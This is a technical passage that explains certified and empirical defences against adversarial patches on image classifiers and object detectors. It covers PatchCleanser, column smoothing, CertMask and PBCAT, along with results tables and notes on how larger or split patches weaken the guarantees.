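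The proof works because the attacked pixels lie together. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with a 3 by 3 patch on an 8 by 8 image. A classifier that uses four pixels chosen at random includes part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for one that uses a 2 by 2 block. Neighbouring pixels also give the classifier more to recognise than scattered ones.

However, a narrow band contains little of the image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images 32 pixels wide, the method classified 83.8% of clean images correctly and certified 57.6% against patches 5 pixels wide. On ImageNet, with bands 25 pixels wide and patches 42 pixels wide, it classified 44.6% of clean images correctly and certified 13.9%.

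Column smoothing gives no guarantee against faint noise over the whole image, because the noise reaches every band. In a test on CIFAR-10, it was somewhat less robust to such noise than an undefended network.

### Covering the patch without finding it

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide one part of the image at a time, so the classifier still sees most of the picture. They don't need to know where the patch is, because they space the masks so that at least one must cover it completely. This requires

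mask width = patch width + step − 1

where the step is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next. For a patch 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, six masks along each side need a step of 33 pixels and a width of 64. The first mask covers columns 0 to 63, so a patch starting at column 32 just fits inside it. A patch starting at column 33 doesn't, but the second mask starts there. The same spacing down the image gives 36 masks.

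One of these masks removes the patch, but the software doesn't know which. It therefore works in two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the most common one. Keep its mask in place, add every mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these predictions agree with the first, return that label.
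3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label on the clean image under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are in the same place. No patch that fits inside a mask can then produce a wrong answer. To see why, let A be a mask that covers the patch. Under A, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the prediction is correct. This rules out an error at each step:

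- Step 1 can't return a wrong label, because the correct prediction under A breaks the agreement.
- Step 2 can't return a wrong label, because adding A as the second mask hides the patch and gives a correct prediction, which again breaks the agreement.
- Step 3 can't return a wrong label either. If the most common label were wrong, step 2 would check the prediction under A. Every second mask would then give the correct label, so the software would already have returned it.

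With 36 masks there are 630 pairs, plus the 36 single masks, so certifying one image takes 666 predictions. Certification also requires the true label. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass, which sets a minimum for accuracy under attack on those images. It doesn't guarantee the answer for any picture that a camera takes later. *MRCert* (2026) describes a masking defence intended to address this by certifying the correct label for images that already contain a patch.

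### Accuracy and computing cost

Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer to compare PatchCleanser with older defences on ImageNet. The patch was a square that covered 2% of the image and could appear anywhere in it.

| Defence | Correct on clean images | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
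| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

The transformer's clean accuracy was 84.8% without any defence, so PatchCleanser lowered it by about one point. The older defences needed classifiers that use only small regions of the image, so part of PatchCleanser's advantage comes from being able to use a better classifier.

Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows. It was 66.4% for patches covering 1% of the image, 59.0% for 3%, 46.1% for 8% and 20.5% for 25%.

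The computing time is a problem for moving vehicles, because a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 9 metres in 672 milliseconds. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames, or running the predictions on several processors at once.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of masking. They arrange the masks so that exactly k of them cover the patch, wherever it is. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the software returns that label. The computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. Across three image collections, the largest gain they report in certified accuracy over PatchCleanser is 13.4%. The guarantee depends on ruling out cases where the patch makes a wrong label also appear exactly k times, because the rule would then have two candidates.

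Other researchers have reduced the computation required by changing the classifier. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to the features inside a network as well as to the image. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), column smoothing requires less computation and is more robust when the classifier is a vision transformer.

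### When a mask hides the meaning

A mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the part of the image needed to classify it. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs, using patches that covered 2.4% of the image and 36 masks that each covered about 9%.

The defence certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test images with a normally trained ResNet-50, and 1.7% with a smaller network. On the smaller network, masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, and the four central masks on 50–59%. A central mask hides the digits on a speed-limit sign, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit images were certified.

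Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, using the central ones more often. The masking rule didn't change, so the proof still applied. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, undefended | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

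With normal training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy on patched images because the network misread many masked signs. Training the network on masked images raised certified accuracy by 55 percentage points.

The normally trained network is a weak baseline, however, because PatchCleanser's designers had already trained their classifiers on partly covered images, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had improved on that training. Comparing against this baseline therefore overstates what is new, though it does show how heavily the defence depends on training.

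The last two columns come from one digital patch per image, placed at random and optimised against the undefended network. A patch designed to defeat the defence could do more damage. Against the worst possible patch of this size, the defended network's accuracy on these images must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%.

### Training on noise, rectangles or both

Adversarial training doesn't prove that the model is robust, but it doesn't slow the finished model down. Engineers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. The result depends on which attack they use.

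Wu and colleagues, whose noise-trained face models did badly against simulated spectacle frames, also trained models on images containing adversarial rectangles. Their software moves a grey rectangle around each image to find where it most disrupts the model's prediction, optimises a pattern inside it, and trains the model on the result. They compared this method with training on whole-image noise and with randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to 1,000 copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. The table shows accuracy under attack for the best version of each method.

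| Defence | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, 10% patch | Traffic signs, 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| Training on whole-image noise | 42.5% | 34.4% | 70.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.5% | 36.3% | 68.2% |
| Training on rectangles | 90.5% | 97.8% | 88.4% |

Training on whole-image noise helped somewhat with the signs, but the face model did worse with it than with no defence. Under whole-image noise of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a face model trained this way was right 73.6% of the time, while the ordinary model was never right. This robustness didn't carry over to patches, just as feature denoising had failed to stop PatchAttack's textured patches.

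Training on one rectangle also helped against separate pieces, since the stop-sign stickers were several small rectangles. But protection fell sharply once patches grew much larger than those used in training. The face model, which was trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image, was still 97.2% accurate when patches covered 15%, but its accuracy fell to 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. The training also lowered accuracy on clean images. The version that did best against stop-sign stickers classified 92.5% of clean traffic signs correctly, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary model.

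All the attacks were digital, and the stop-sign test used only 40 images. The patch tests on faces and traffic signs used universal patches at random positions, which are easier to defend against than patches optimised for each image.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) combines both kinds of training for object detectors. During training, each object has a 50% chance of carrying a patch. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most. Pixel values inside these squares can change by up to 64 on the 0–255 scale. The method also adds noise of up to 4 over the whole image.

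They tested the method on Thys and colleagues' patch for hiding people and on two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The table shows average precision for Faster R-CNN, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box (IoU) is at least 0.5.

| Training | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Whole-image noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
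| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Two other tables in the paper give 63.3% for PBCAT against AdvTexture. Without an attack, PBCAT's average precision on the photographs used for the patch test was 95.4%, less than one point below the 96.2% for ordinary training.

Training on square patches alone did not help this detector, although training on rectangles had worked well for Wu and colleagues' classifiers. This may be because Wu and colleagues allowed changes about twice as large inside their rectangles. The two teams also studied different tasks, so the comparison can't settle the question.

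Adding square patches to the training noise helped against a patch, but gave worse results against clothing than noise alone. PBCAT did much better against clothing by breaking the patch into pieces and keeping selected ones. Keeping a random half of the pieces instead reduced average precision to 59.0% against the patch and 14.2% against AdvTexture. Training on one solid square may therefore leave a model poorly prepared for attacks with a different shape.

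The benefit varied between detectors. On FCOS, ordinary training already gave 53.9% against the patch, while whole-image noise training gave 29.9% and PBCAT only 58.0%. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT raised the result against the patch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

Li and colleagues also ran the PBCAT detector on four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing. They say it found the wearers in most frames but don't give a count. They argue that digital tests are enough because physical attacks usually succeed less often than digital ones, but a digital test shows robustness only to the patterns and views it includes.

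### Looking for a patch's trace

Other defences search the image for a patch's statistical trace, such as a cluster of abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or a region of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. Some researchers call this trace the patch's "signature". The defences then blank or smooth any suspicious region before the model processes the image.

A compact patch is easier to find because it alters only one part of the image. But an attacker who smooths the pattern so that it survives being photographed also removes some of the abrupt changes a defender would search for. Ordinary scenes also contain busy textures, so a sensitive search will sometimes blank out harmless parts of the picture.

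The harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises the patch against the model and its defence together. Li and colleagues tested several patch-finding defences against such attacks. Jedi detects patches by their high entropy, Segment and Complete (SAC) detects and masks them, and local gradients smoothing (LGS) suppresses suspicious regions. AD-YOLO trains an object detector to detect patches as well as objects. The table gives average precision, as before.

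| Defence | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| AD-YOLO | 39.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SAC | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Jedi and SAC helped considerably against the patch, and both did slightly better than training on whole-image noise. LGS did worse than no defence. Jedi scored higher than SAC in Li and colleagues' table, although they describe SAC as the best defence in this comparison that doesn't use adversarial training.

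None of the four offered useful protection against the clothing. A pattern that covers most of a person leaves no small region to remove, and blanking out the whole pattern would hide much of the person too.

Detecting a patch also doesn't identify the object. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, a masking defence that only raises an alarm. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But the guarantee from Minority Reports is weaker, because an attacker can make the system raise an alarm every time, and a driverless car would still have to decide what to do.

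### Size, shape and number

A certificate applies only to patches that meet its assumptions, including a maximum size. If a flat sticker faces a camera and the distance between them halves, the sticker becomes twice as wide in the image. A patch 32 pixels wide grows to 64 pixels, and a certificate designed for 32 pixels no longer covers it. A defender can design a certificate for larger patches, but Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% for 32-pixel patches to 46.1% for 64-pixel patches.

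The patch's shape also matters, because a long, thin strip that takes up only 1% of the image can still be too long for a square mask to cover. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every possible rectangle with that area. On 500 ImageNet images, this reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% for squares to 49.8%.

Splitting one patch covering 2% of the image into two patches covering 1% each lowered certified accuracy from 63.2% to 45.8%. Removing two patches takes two masks, so the proof has to check combinations of up to four masks instead of two. With 36 masks to choose from, the number of combinations grows from 666 to 66,711.

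Column smoothing has the same weakness. The 32-pixel patch in the example touched 50 bands, so the leading class needed a lead of more than 100 votes. An attacker could cut that patch into four squares, each 16 pixels wide, with the same total area, and spread them across the image. Each square would touch 16 + 19 − 1 = 34 bands, for a total of 136, so the lead would have to be about 272. There are only 224 votes, so the method couldn't certify any image against this attack.

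In 2024, researchers reported at NDSS, a computer security conference, that patches split into scattered pieces can evade certified defences that assume one contiguous patch. Such patches can also be practical to print, as Eykholt and colleagues had already shown with separate stickers on a stop sign.
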